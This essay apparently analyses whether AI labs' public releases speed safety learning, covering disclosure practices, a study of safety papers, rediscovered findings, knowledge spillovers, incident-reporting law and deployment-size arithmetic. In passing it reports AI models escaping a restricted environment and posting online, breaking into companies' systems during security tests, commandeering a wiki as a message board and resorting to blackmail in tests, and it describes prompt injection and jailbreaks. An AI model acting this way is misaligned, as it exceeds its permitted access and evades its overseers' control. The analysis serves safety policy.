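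A lab with poor tests has more to learn from its users. If OpenAI had tested for sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it might have held the update back, and deployment would not have produced one of its best-known lessons. A long list of such lessons may therefore reflect weak testing.

Labs can also keep failures quiet, so the public record may understate what they have learned. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and outsiders made this public before OpenAI did. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face hack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused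 to answer. EU law requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators, but OpenAI's framework for public disclosure is voluntary.

Companies' choices about what to publish can easily distort comparisons between them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the testing group METR, includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Anthropic had published 21 of them and OpenAI 3. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often, or that Anthropic learns seven times as much from deployment. METR warns that many of the public descriptions contain too little information to interpret easily.

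Independent investigators could settle some of these questions. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. An investigator with similar access to the records of a release could check whether the lab's testers had already found what the lab says it learned from its users, or whether the information was already in logs that nobody had read.

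## Could researchers without that lab's models have found the same things?

Outsiders can't read a lab's logs, so they could not have found the failures that OpenAI discovered in its own logs in 2026. But most published safety research is theory or experiments, and many of the experiments use models that anyone can download. If outsiders could have found the same things using older or smaller models, the lab's newest model did little to speed up those findings.

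### How much safety research needs a frontier model

In September 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong tried to measure how much technical AI safety research depends on frontier models. The contributor used three yearly reviews of the field to gather 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 by how much each one's central result depended on frontier capability. The other 44 had too little evidence for a score.

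| Score | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result doesn't depend on access to AI models | A mathematical definition of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller or older models were enough | A defence against unforeseen attacks, tested on Llama-2-7B | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones showed the same thing | Tests in which AI agents resorted to blackmail | 32.9% |
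| 4 | Only a frontier model could have established the result | Training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers | 2.7% |

64.4% of the scored work needed neither a frontier model nor help from a stronger one, and only 13 contributions needed a frontier model. A paper did not get a 4 just for using a frontier model. The blackmail tests included some of the best models of 2025, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

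The most cited papers depended more on strong models. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% scored a 4 and 47.9% scored a 3. Frontier labs were involved in 52% of these papers, compared with 36% of all papers whose origin was known. This is some evidence that the labs mattered to important research, but citations are a rough measure of importance, and papers about famous chatbots may attract more readers whatever they find. Only 6.1% of papers with an author at a frontier lab scored a 4, compared with 1.1% of other papers, and those percentages represent just nine and three papers.

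The differences between subfields are larger. Research on control and monitoring, which designs safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them, had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9%. Testing such safeguards on a weak model doesn't prove much, because a weak model has little ability to get round them. In research on evaluations, 62.5% of papers scored a 3. By contrast, all 43 theoretical papers scored a 1 or a 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability. Interpretability researchers do need a model's weights, as Anthropic pointed out, but they have rarely needed the weights of one of the best models.

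### How far to trust the scores

The author has checked only ten papers by hand, and gave the same score as GPT-5.6 on five. On the other five, one judge gave a 2 and the other a 3, with GPT-5.6 giving the higher score on four. The share of work that stronger models helped may therefore be lower than 32.9%. The check hardly tests the 2.7% figure, because neither judge gave any of the ten papers a 4. Even if a quarter of all papers deserved a 4, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

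The author also had GPT-5.6 score a sample of 100 papers using differently worded instructions. Five of the 100 got a 4 when the wording favoured the labs' view, and none did when it favoured the critics' view. The low figure therefore doesn't depend much on the wording, although GPT-5.6 could be making the same mistake each time.

A bigger problem is that the dataset leaves out whatever labs never publish, and research on unreleased models is especially likely to stay private. If the labs had another 100 unpublished findings that all needed a frontier model, the share of findings that needed one would rise from 2.7% to about 20%, still a minority but enough to change how we would interpret the result.

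The study also doesn't estimate what would have happened without frontier models. A score of 2 means a weaker model was enough to show the result, but it doesn't measure whether, or how soon, somebody with a weaker model would have thought of the experiment.

The scores measure how much a paper needed access to frontier models, not whether those models had to be released. The paper on reasoning about safety rules scored a 4 because its experiments needed OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI ran them before releasing the model. So even the 2.7% is not the share of research that needed a release. Outsiders, though, can usually use a lab's best models only because the lab sells access to them. Of the 330 papers that used identifiable models, 64% combined open and closed models, as did 72% of the highly cited ones. Releases clearly help outside researchers, but mostly by giving them a model to experiment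 on, and a lab could give them that access without releasing the model to the public.

The study compared each paper's models with the best available at the time. Many models that counted as ordinary in 2025 would have been at the frontier a few years earlier, so research that used them still depended on earlier frontier development. The share of contributions that scored a 1 or a 2 fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had arrived, and has hardly changed since. Yet the share that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. Researchers made good use of chat models once they existed, but have seldom needed the newest one. If the whole industry had stopped in 2021, a good deal of this research could not have happened, but most of it could have gone ahead without any one lab's latest model.

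### Methods that had to wait for larger models

Some methods need large models, as Anthropic argued, but that isn't always a reason to start work on them early. Discussing the value of RLHF research with a critic soon after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano conceded that most work building on RLHF had not worked very well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He found this the most compelling argument against the impact of RLHF research, because one could have waited until other people did it anyway and spent the time on approaches that work better at smaller scale.

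Christiano had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier parts, to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about 100.

If a method can't work until models reach a certain size, a team that starts two years before then may finish only slightly ahead of a team that starts when the models arrive. The early team's advantage is whatever preparation it managed to do on weaker models. A lab could reply that waiting has a drawback, because the research then begins just as the models that need overseeing come into use. Waiting also works only if somebody else builds the larger models, so Christiano's point applies to one group's choice of research and not to the whole industry.

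### Findings that more than one group made

In a few cases, a second group reached the same finding soon after the first, but it is hard to tell whether the groups worked independently.

One concerns the insides of language models. In a small model that Anthropic studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which makes it hard to say what the neuron is for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks the model's activity into more meaningful parts. If $x$ is the list of neuron values for a piece of text, the autoencoder approximates it as

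$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so only a few patterns are present for any one text. Many of the patterns turn out to have a recognisable meaning, such as text in Arabic.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported success with this method less than a month apart. Only the second team worked at Anthropic. A member of Cunningham's team later wrote that both teams had probably been pleasantly surprised to learn about the other. The teams did the work separately, but they didn't come up with the idea independently, because both had followed an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey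 and colleagues, which was itself a response to a paper from Anthropic.

Neither team needed a frontier model. Cunningham's team used open models with 70 million and 410 million weights. They estimated that Anthropic's model, which had only one layer, had about 13 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth the size of GPT-3. Anthropic helped outsiders here by publishing an idea, which it could have done without deploying anything.

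Prompt injection is a better example of independent discovery. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to process, and the model follows them. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) describes how Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that told it to ignore the request and write something else, which it did. The security company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI four months before Goodside's examples, in a first email included in its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Since that report was still secret, Goodside had probably not heard of it.

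Both discoverers were outsiders using GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, so this finding depended on deployment. But OpenAI would have needed only one of them to learn of the problem. If it had offered GPT-3 to fewer people and Preamble had not been among them, it would have found out about four months later.

The most recent research example is a training method called inoculation prompting. Models often learn unwanted behaviour from their training data along with something useful. The method adds an instruction to the data that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, which makes the model less likely to adopt it as a general habit and show it when the instruction is later removed. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction,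 the trained model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the method on a programme run by Anthropic, while most of Tan's team worked at universities and a non-profit. Both papers and the post that announced them share the main title *Inoculation prompting*. According to the post, the groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects and agreed to publish together. The post also mentions concurrent work by Azarbal and colleagues, but Azarbal co-wrote the Wichers paper, so that was hardly a third independent group.

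Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. When they repeated some of them on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the results were similar and in some ways stronger. Later research has continued on small models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter models used in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*. Access to GPT-4.1 was convenient, but researchers would probably have developed inoculation prompting at about the same time without it.

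The break-ins during security tests in 2026 are a less clear case. Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement, and urged other labs to do the same. In May, before either announcement, Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies during a test by the security firm Irregular. Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal reported it in September (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

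| Finding | First group | Next group | Gap | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Preamble, 3 May 2022 (private) | Goodside, 11 September 2022 | 4 months | Probably, but on the same lab's model |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 4 October 2023 | Under 1 month | Separate work on a shared idea |
| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues, October 2025 | Wichers and colleagues, October 2025 | None, by agreement | Mostly |
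| Break-ins during tests: OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 | 9 days | No |
| Break-ins during tests: OpenAI and Google | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | Google, September 2026 | 2 months | Probably, since Google's incidents came first |

These gaps are short partly because people seldom repeat a finding once it is public. Like Ogburn and Thomas's list of inventions, the table also leaves out everything that only one group found, so it shows that a second group can be very close behind, but not how often this happens.

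Independence is even harder to judge when people move between labs. Christiano's critic refused to count Anthropic's work on RLHF as evidence that others would have developed the technique, because many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

Groups can also converge because they are all responding to the same surprising result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder. It identified internal features that resembled a "toxic persona", and found that strengthening or weakening them changed the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several other groups that reached similar conclusions.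 OpenAI was following up a discovery by outsiders, and without its work somebody else would probably have reached much the same answer within the year.

### The distance between labs as a ceiling

Rivals can't find some failures until they have a comparable model. If they find those failures soon after they get one, the leader's deployment brings the lessons forward by at most roughly the time rivals take to catch up.

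The gap between frontier developers seems to be small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026; quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei had a reason to stress how close the race is, since he was explaining why delaying Anthropic's next model by six weeks was a real sacrifice. But the benchmark comparison discussed earlier also put the leading models a little over 4 months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagreed with Amodei about how long a slowdown needs to be, but also thought that the American lead over China was nowhere near "many years".

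To see when the ceiling holds, let $G$ be the time between the leader and a follower having comparable models. Suppose the leader finds a failure $s_L$ months after it has its model, and the follower would find it $s_F$ months after it has its own. The counterfactual advance is

$$A = G + s_F - s_L$$

If both labs would take equally long to find a failure, the advance equals the gap between them, $G$. With a gap of 3 months, a leader that finds a failure after 2 months of use brings the finding forward by 3 months if the follower would also have needed 2 months of use, and by 15 months if it would have needed 14. If the follower watches its users more closely and would have needed only 1 month, the advance is 2 months. When there are several followers, the advance depends on whichever would have found the failure first, so the 6 to 12 month gap between American and Chinese labs matters only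 if the leader's American rivals would have missed the failure.

The same reasoning applies to a delay. If a lab deploys six weeks later than planned and then learns just as quickly, its own lessons arrive at most six weeks later. Any that a rival finds in the meantime are known even sooner. So if the alternative is to release the same model six weeks later, a lab can't count everything it would learn as a reason to release immediately.

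A lab can have the evidence for a finding and still miss it because it isn't looking. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to other organisations' systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, which is longer than the usual gap between American labs, and the company started looking for such cases only because of OpenAI's announcement. Without that announcement the delay could have been much longer. OpenAI may therefore have helped Anthropic by more than its lead would suggest, although the lesson it shared came from testing, not from a release.

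Searching transcripts has become easier, however. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If labs routinely search their records like this, $s_F$ should shrink and the ceiling should hold more often.

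**When the follower does not publish.** A lab that finds a failure can fix its own model at once, but other labs have to wait until they hear about it. *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google kept quiet for months about incidents that took place in May. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only labs not to disclose a security lapse. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not spoken up, other labs might have learned nothing from Google until the press found out. The formula then needs an extra term for the follower's silence, about four months in this case. The leader's silence counts against the leader in the same way, and OpenAI had known about prompt injection for four months when Goodside told the public.

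The follower's progress may also depend on the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. If a Chinese lab is 9 months behind now but would have been 15 months behind without an American release to learn from, the release brought the lesson forward by up to 15 months, not 9. But the extra 6 months add little to safety, because the release also gave the Chinese lab a model with the same failure 6 months sooner, so it needed the lesson sooner too.

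A failure may also come from something peculiar to the leader's training, so the follower might never find it. The leader could then discover it long before the follower would, but the discovery would be less useful to the follower, whose models don't have the fault.

The ceiling applies only when researchers lacked a capable enough model, which was not what held up most of the research in the LessWrong study. People could have trained sparse autoencoders on small language models well before 2023, but they lacked the idea or had not got round to trying it. The wait for that kind of finding depends on how many people are looking and what they look for. At the few percent a year that Clancy estimated for science in general, the wait would be decades. A lab that publishes such an idea may bring safety progress forward by years, but it can do so with a small model that has no users.

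## Does what one lab learns reach the others?

A lab that finds a failure and keeps quiet about it makes only its own models safer. Other labs have to run into the same failure themselves, which exposes their users to the same harm.

Silence also shortens the head start that a finding gives everyone else. The earlier estimates assumed that a lab announces each finding at once. If it waits $d$ years, the others benefit only if none of them would have made the finding by then, so the expected advance falls from $1/r$ to

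$$\int_d^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{e^{-rd}}{r}$$

If three rivals would each need a year on average to find a failure, a four-month silence by its discoverer, as with prompt injection, cuts the expected advance from 4 months to about six weeks. For an obscure failure, with an $r$ of 0.1 and a two-year limit, the same silence cuts the advance from 22 months to 18. So an obscure finding is still worth publishing late, but it doesn't help other labs if its discoverer never publishes it.

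### What economists have measured

Economists have looked for spillovers in patents, production costs and research spending. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) checked how often a patent came from the same place as the one it cited. Industries cluster, so two patents on similar technology might come from the same city even if neither inventor had heard of the other. The researchers therefore compared the citing patents with similar patents that didn't cite the original. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same place as the original, especially the same metropolitan area. The local effect faded very slowly, and they found no evidence that more basic inventions spread any faster.

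Patent citations show where some knowledge went, but not how much good it did, and they miss anything people pass on without citing. The result also depends on how closely the comparison patents match. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeated the exercise on patents granted between 1976 and 2006 and tried several ways of matching them. In AI, distance probably matters little for published papers, which anyone can read the same day. It may matter more for practical knowledge, such as how to run a monitoring system without constant false alarms.

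Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured something closer to what AI labs claim to gain from deployment. They studied 32 makers of DRAM, a type of computer memory chip, from 1974 to 1992. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much of this experience came from a firm's own production and how much from everyone else's. In simplified form, if $Q_i$ is the firm's own cumulative output and $Q$ is the world's, the firm's experience is

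$$E_i = Q_i + s\,(Q - Q_i)$$

An $s$ of 0 means firms learn only from their own production, and an $s$ of 1 means they learn as much from a rival's chip as from their own. Estimates of $s$ averaged 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for foreign firms, so a firm learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from someone else's. But the rest of the world makes far more chips than any one firm, so at an $s$ of 0.3, a firm with a tenth of world output gets nearly three times as much experience from others as from itself.

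The estimate is uncertain, partly because Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs and had to infer them from prices and market shares using a model of competition. Their first method gave very imprecise estimates of $s$, and their more precise estimates rely on a simplification that they say may overstate spillovers. They also couldn't tell how knowledge passed between firms. It may have spread when engineers changed jobs or traded information. Firms in joint ventures didn't seem to learn more from each other than from outsiders, though the data on this were poor. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another kind of memory chip and also found significant spillovers, though firms still learned mostly from their own production.

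The two studies differ on whether experience carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found weak signs of it in two of seven generations, while Gruber found it throughout. This matters for AI because labs replace their models quickly. If little experience carries over from one model to the next, a lesson that takes a year to reach a rival may arrive after the rival has retired the model it applied to.

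Partial spillovers also change the earlier estimate of what happens when one lab holds back, because that estimate assumed that labs learn fully from each other. Suppose again that cumulative use triples every year, but now there are four equal labs, one of which never deploys. Suppose also that the people who would have used its models don't move to another lab, and that all improvement comes from use.

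| Share of others' experience that each lab absorbs ($s$) | Delay for the three labs that deploy | Delay for the lab that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 0.3 | 1.9 months | 8.2 months |
| 0 | None | It learns nothing from use |

When labs share little of what they learn, a lab that doesn't deploy delays its own safety learning more and its rivals' learning less. This gives the lab a stronger private reason to deploy, but weakens its claim that deploying makes the whole industry safer. The lab's own delay is also less serious than 8.2 months suggests, because a lab that isn't deploying has no users to protect yet.

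Research spending is harder to study, because a rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas or hurt it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects. They isolated the effect of research by using changes in federal and state tax incentives that altered its cost for American firms. The benefit from shared ideas was larger than the harm from lost customers. The return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research, so firms will tend to do too little of it.

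That supports subsidising or requiring safety research. But Bloom and colleagues measured research of every kind, so their result isn't evidence that safety research spreads better than research on making models more powerful. They also found that smaller firms' research benefited other firms less, because smaller firms work more in technological niches. By analogy, a lab working on the same problems as everyone else may give other labs more knowledge they can use than a specialist does, about both safety and capabilities.

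### What the labs have shared

According to Amodei, once a company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it. He also asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This explains how good practice could spread, but it doesn't show how soon rivals adopted any particular method.

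Few methods have clear adoption dates. Anthropic published its work on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, and OpenAI used one in 2025 to investigate why training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more broadly. The delay was therefore at most about two years, but OpenAI may have started using the method much earlier.

News of a failure can travel much faster. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic took nine days to find and announce its own break-ins. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Once a lab knew that such break-ins could happen, it only had to search its own records for them, which takes less time than preventing the next one.

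Labs can also run their safety tests on each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each lab relaxed some of its models' safeguards to make this possible. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

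OpenAI's account of what it learned from Anthropic's tests mostly confirms what it already knew. It had already found that its reasoning models did well, and the weaknesses that Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. The least familiar material was a set of scenarios on subjects such as whistleblowing and spirituality. A company has some reason to say that it already knew about its weaknesses, but if OpenAI was right, the exercise produced few findings sooner than they would have come anyway. It would also suggest a high rediscovery rate, because the two labs were already finding much the same problems independently.

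The exercise also showed a limit to sharing tests, since a test designed for one lab's models may miss weaknesses in another's. In one test, OpenAI took conversations that its testers had designed to break its own models and replayed them word for word to Claude. Both Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because the attacks targeted OpenAI's models. Passing a rival's test shows that a model doesn't share the rival's known faults, but Claude may have had other weaknesses that these conversations didn't touch.

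Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a standing body for cooperation on safety. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the members' private exchanges speed up safety work. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

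American nuclear companies created an institute with a similar purpose after Three Mile Island, but it worked alongside a federal regulator that was tightening its own inspections. According to The Information, the labs plan to run their organization without government oversight.

### What the law makes them report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. A reporting deadline can't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed, and OpenAI learned of three of its June 2026 incidents only in August or September. A company also has to hear about problems from its own staff. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing a new process for such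 internal reports in September, when it disclosed six more incidents.

The Hugging Face hack was an early test of these laws. California officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from company disclosures, hacked companies, government testers and independent researchers. One of the year's most useful safety lessons therefore spread even though no law required anyone to publish it.

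Reporting to a government is also different from telling other labs. If officials keep a report confidential, they may learn to regulate better, but other labs won't know to search their own logs for the same failure. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called in October 2026 for a trial of international incident reporting, so that lessons from serious incidents don't stay inside one country or company.

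Laws aimed at the largest developers also miss failures that involve models anyone can download. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, and that the worm could change its strategy along the way. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting, because the developer of a downloaded model may never find out what it did.

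### What the labs hold back

In autumn 2026, METR used a large amount of Anthropic's private data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of concern that the confidential details might help competitors move faster.

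METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important types of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, which is when other experts would most want to see it for themselves. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Another lab that wanted to know whether its own models had reached the same point would have to repeat much of the work.

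Anthropic has been more open on other subjects. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and the public version left out only five passages that METR saw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

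The subject probably explains much of the difference. A rival learns little about how to build a better model from evidence that a model might sabotage its developer, but it may learn a lot from evidence about what makes research faster. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore both commercial and safety-related. Some of the evidence that would best warn people about rapid progress may also be the hardest to publish.

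### How a training trick got out

Capabilities spread between labs too, sometimes by accident. The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had been working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It came up with PowerCool, a method that lowers the learning rate along a power-law curve. The learning rate controls how far each training step adjusts the weights, and trainers usually lower it towards the end of training. OpenAI's model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the method on the contest's public page.

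OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive world records cited it, and the number of training steps fell from 3,030 in the first to 2,890 in the last. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Claude found the post and built on its method. The contestants may not all have found the post independently, since they can also build on each other's entries. Nobody has shown that Anthropic, or any other lab, used PowerCool to train a frontier model.

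Still, the episode allows a rare comparison, because it produced a capability lesson and a safety lesson at nearly the same time. OpenAI published its account of the safety lesson on 20 July, several weeks after it had built new safeguards and started to restore access. By then the training method had already gone through six records, so outsiders had the capability lesson at least weeks before the safety lesson.

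Contestants could also use a published method more easily than a rival lab could use OpenAI's findings. A contestant could copy PowerCool, run the training and see whether the number of steps fell. OpenAI explained that labs should monitor a long task as a whole, but a rival would have to build its own monitor, and would find out how well it worked only when one of its own models misbehaved. A lab also has a commercial reason to adopt anything that makes training cheaper.

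A researcher who moves to a rival lab may bring safety knowledge, such as a better way to test for deception, along with everything they know about training. Chinese labs that distil American models gain capability even if nobody publishes or changes jobs, but they don't necessarily get the American labs' monitoring systems or incident records.

On this evidence, capability improvements that become public probably spread faster than methods for making models safer. But labs keep many of their best training methods secret, and news of one lab's break-ins led to discoveries at another within nine days. The comparison also rests largely on one accidental leak and one wave of disclosures, both from 2026. Labs could improve the comparison by publishing the date they first used each safety method a rival had published. This would reveal very little about how they train their models.

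## How large and how public must a deployment be?

A lab that decides against general release can usually still let its own staff, contractors, outside testers or a few chosen customers use the model. The safety argument for general release depends on what millions of extra users would reveal that these smaller groups would not. The extra users would reveal little more about common failures, but perhaps a lot about rare ones and about people who set out to cause harm.

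### Counting the uses

Suppose a failure occurs in a share $p$ of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it never occurs in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a lab needs that number to be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, when $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

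A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 uses to find. A thousand employees could supply that by using the model 30 times each. OpenAI had 120,000 coding sessions from its employees when it predicted how GPT-5.5 would behave. A failure that occurs once in 100 million uses takes about 300 million uses to find, which normally requires a consumer product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so it would have passed that number in less than a week even if each user sent only one message.

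Private use can also be very large. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards. By the formula, 133 million exchanges are enough to find a failure that occurs once in 44 million, if contractors use the model as customers do, which they probably don't. The missing filters also show that a private deployment isn't necessarily safe.

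The lab also has to notice the failure. If each use fails with probability $p$ and monitoring catches a share $q$ of failures, the lab needs about $3/(pq)$ uses for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Raising $q$ from 20% to 80% helps detection as much as quadrupling the number of users, without exposing anyone new to the model.

The same arithmetic is a reason to expand in steps. If a lab sees no failures in $n$ uses, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 30,000 uses without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, so if the lab then jumped to 300 million uses, it could see 30,000 failures. If it instead expanded to 300,000 uses, it should expect no more than about 30 failures before it could pause and investigate.

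### Users who are not alike

The formula assumes that every use has the same chance of causing the failure. In practice, some people are much more likely to cause it than others. Suppose one person in 1,000 uses a model in an unusual way that makes it fail in a tenth of their conversations, and that it never fails for anyone else. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 30,000 conversations are no longer always enough:

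| People in the trial | Conversations each | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 14% |
| 300 | 100 | 74% |

Even this assumes the lab picks people at random. If the failure affects people in a mental health crisis, or people writing in a language that nobody at the lab speaks, a trial among staff could run for years without revealing it. A lab can partly correct for this by recruiting varied testers, but only for the differences it thinks of.

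Adversaries break the assumption more completely, because they are trying to make the model fail and they learn from each attempt, so a trial has no fixed $p$ to measure. A skilled attacker might find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion messages. Once attackers share a method, its frequency can rise from almost nothing to thousands of uses a day. A lab can replace an enormous amount of ordinary use by hiring good attackers, but the ones it can hire may not try what a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would.

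### GPT-2 and the meaning of caution

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt at a compromise between secrecy and full release. The company announced the model in February, gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration, released a partial version and published the full model months later. Critics at the time called the company's warnings about misuse overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

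In its 2025 post on safety, OpenAI said this "outsized caution" came from its earlier belief that advanced AI would arrive in a sudden jump, and contrasted that caution with iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company was rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He denied that a belief in sudden jumps played any part in that approach. He also worried that, under the company's new account, people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release.

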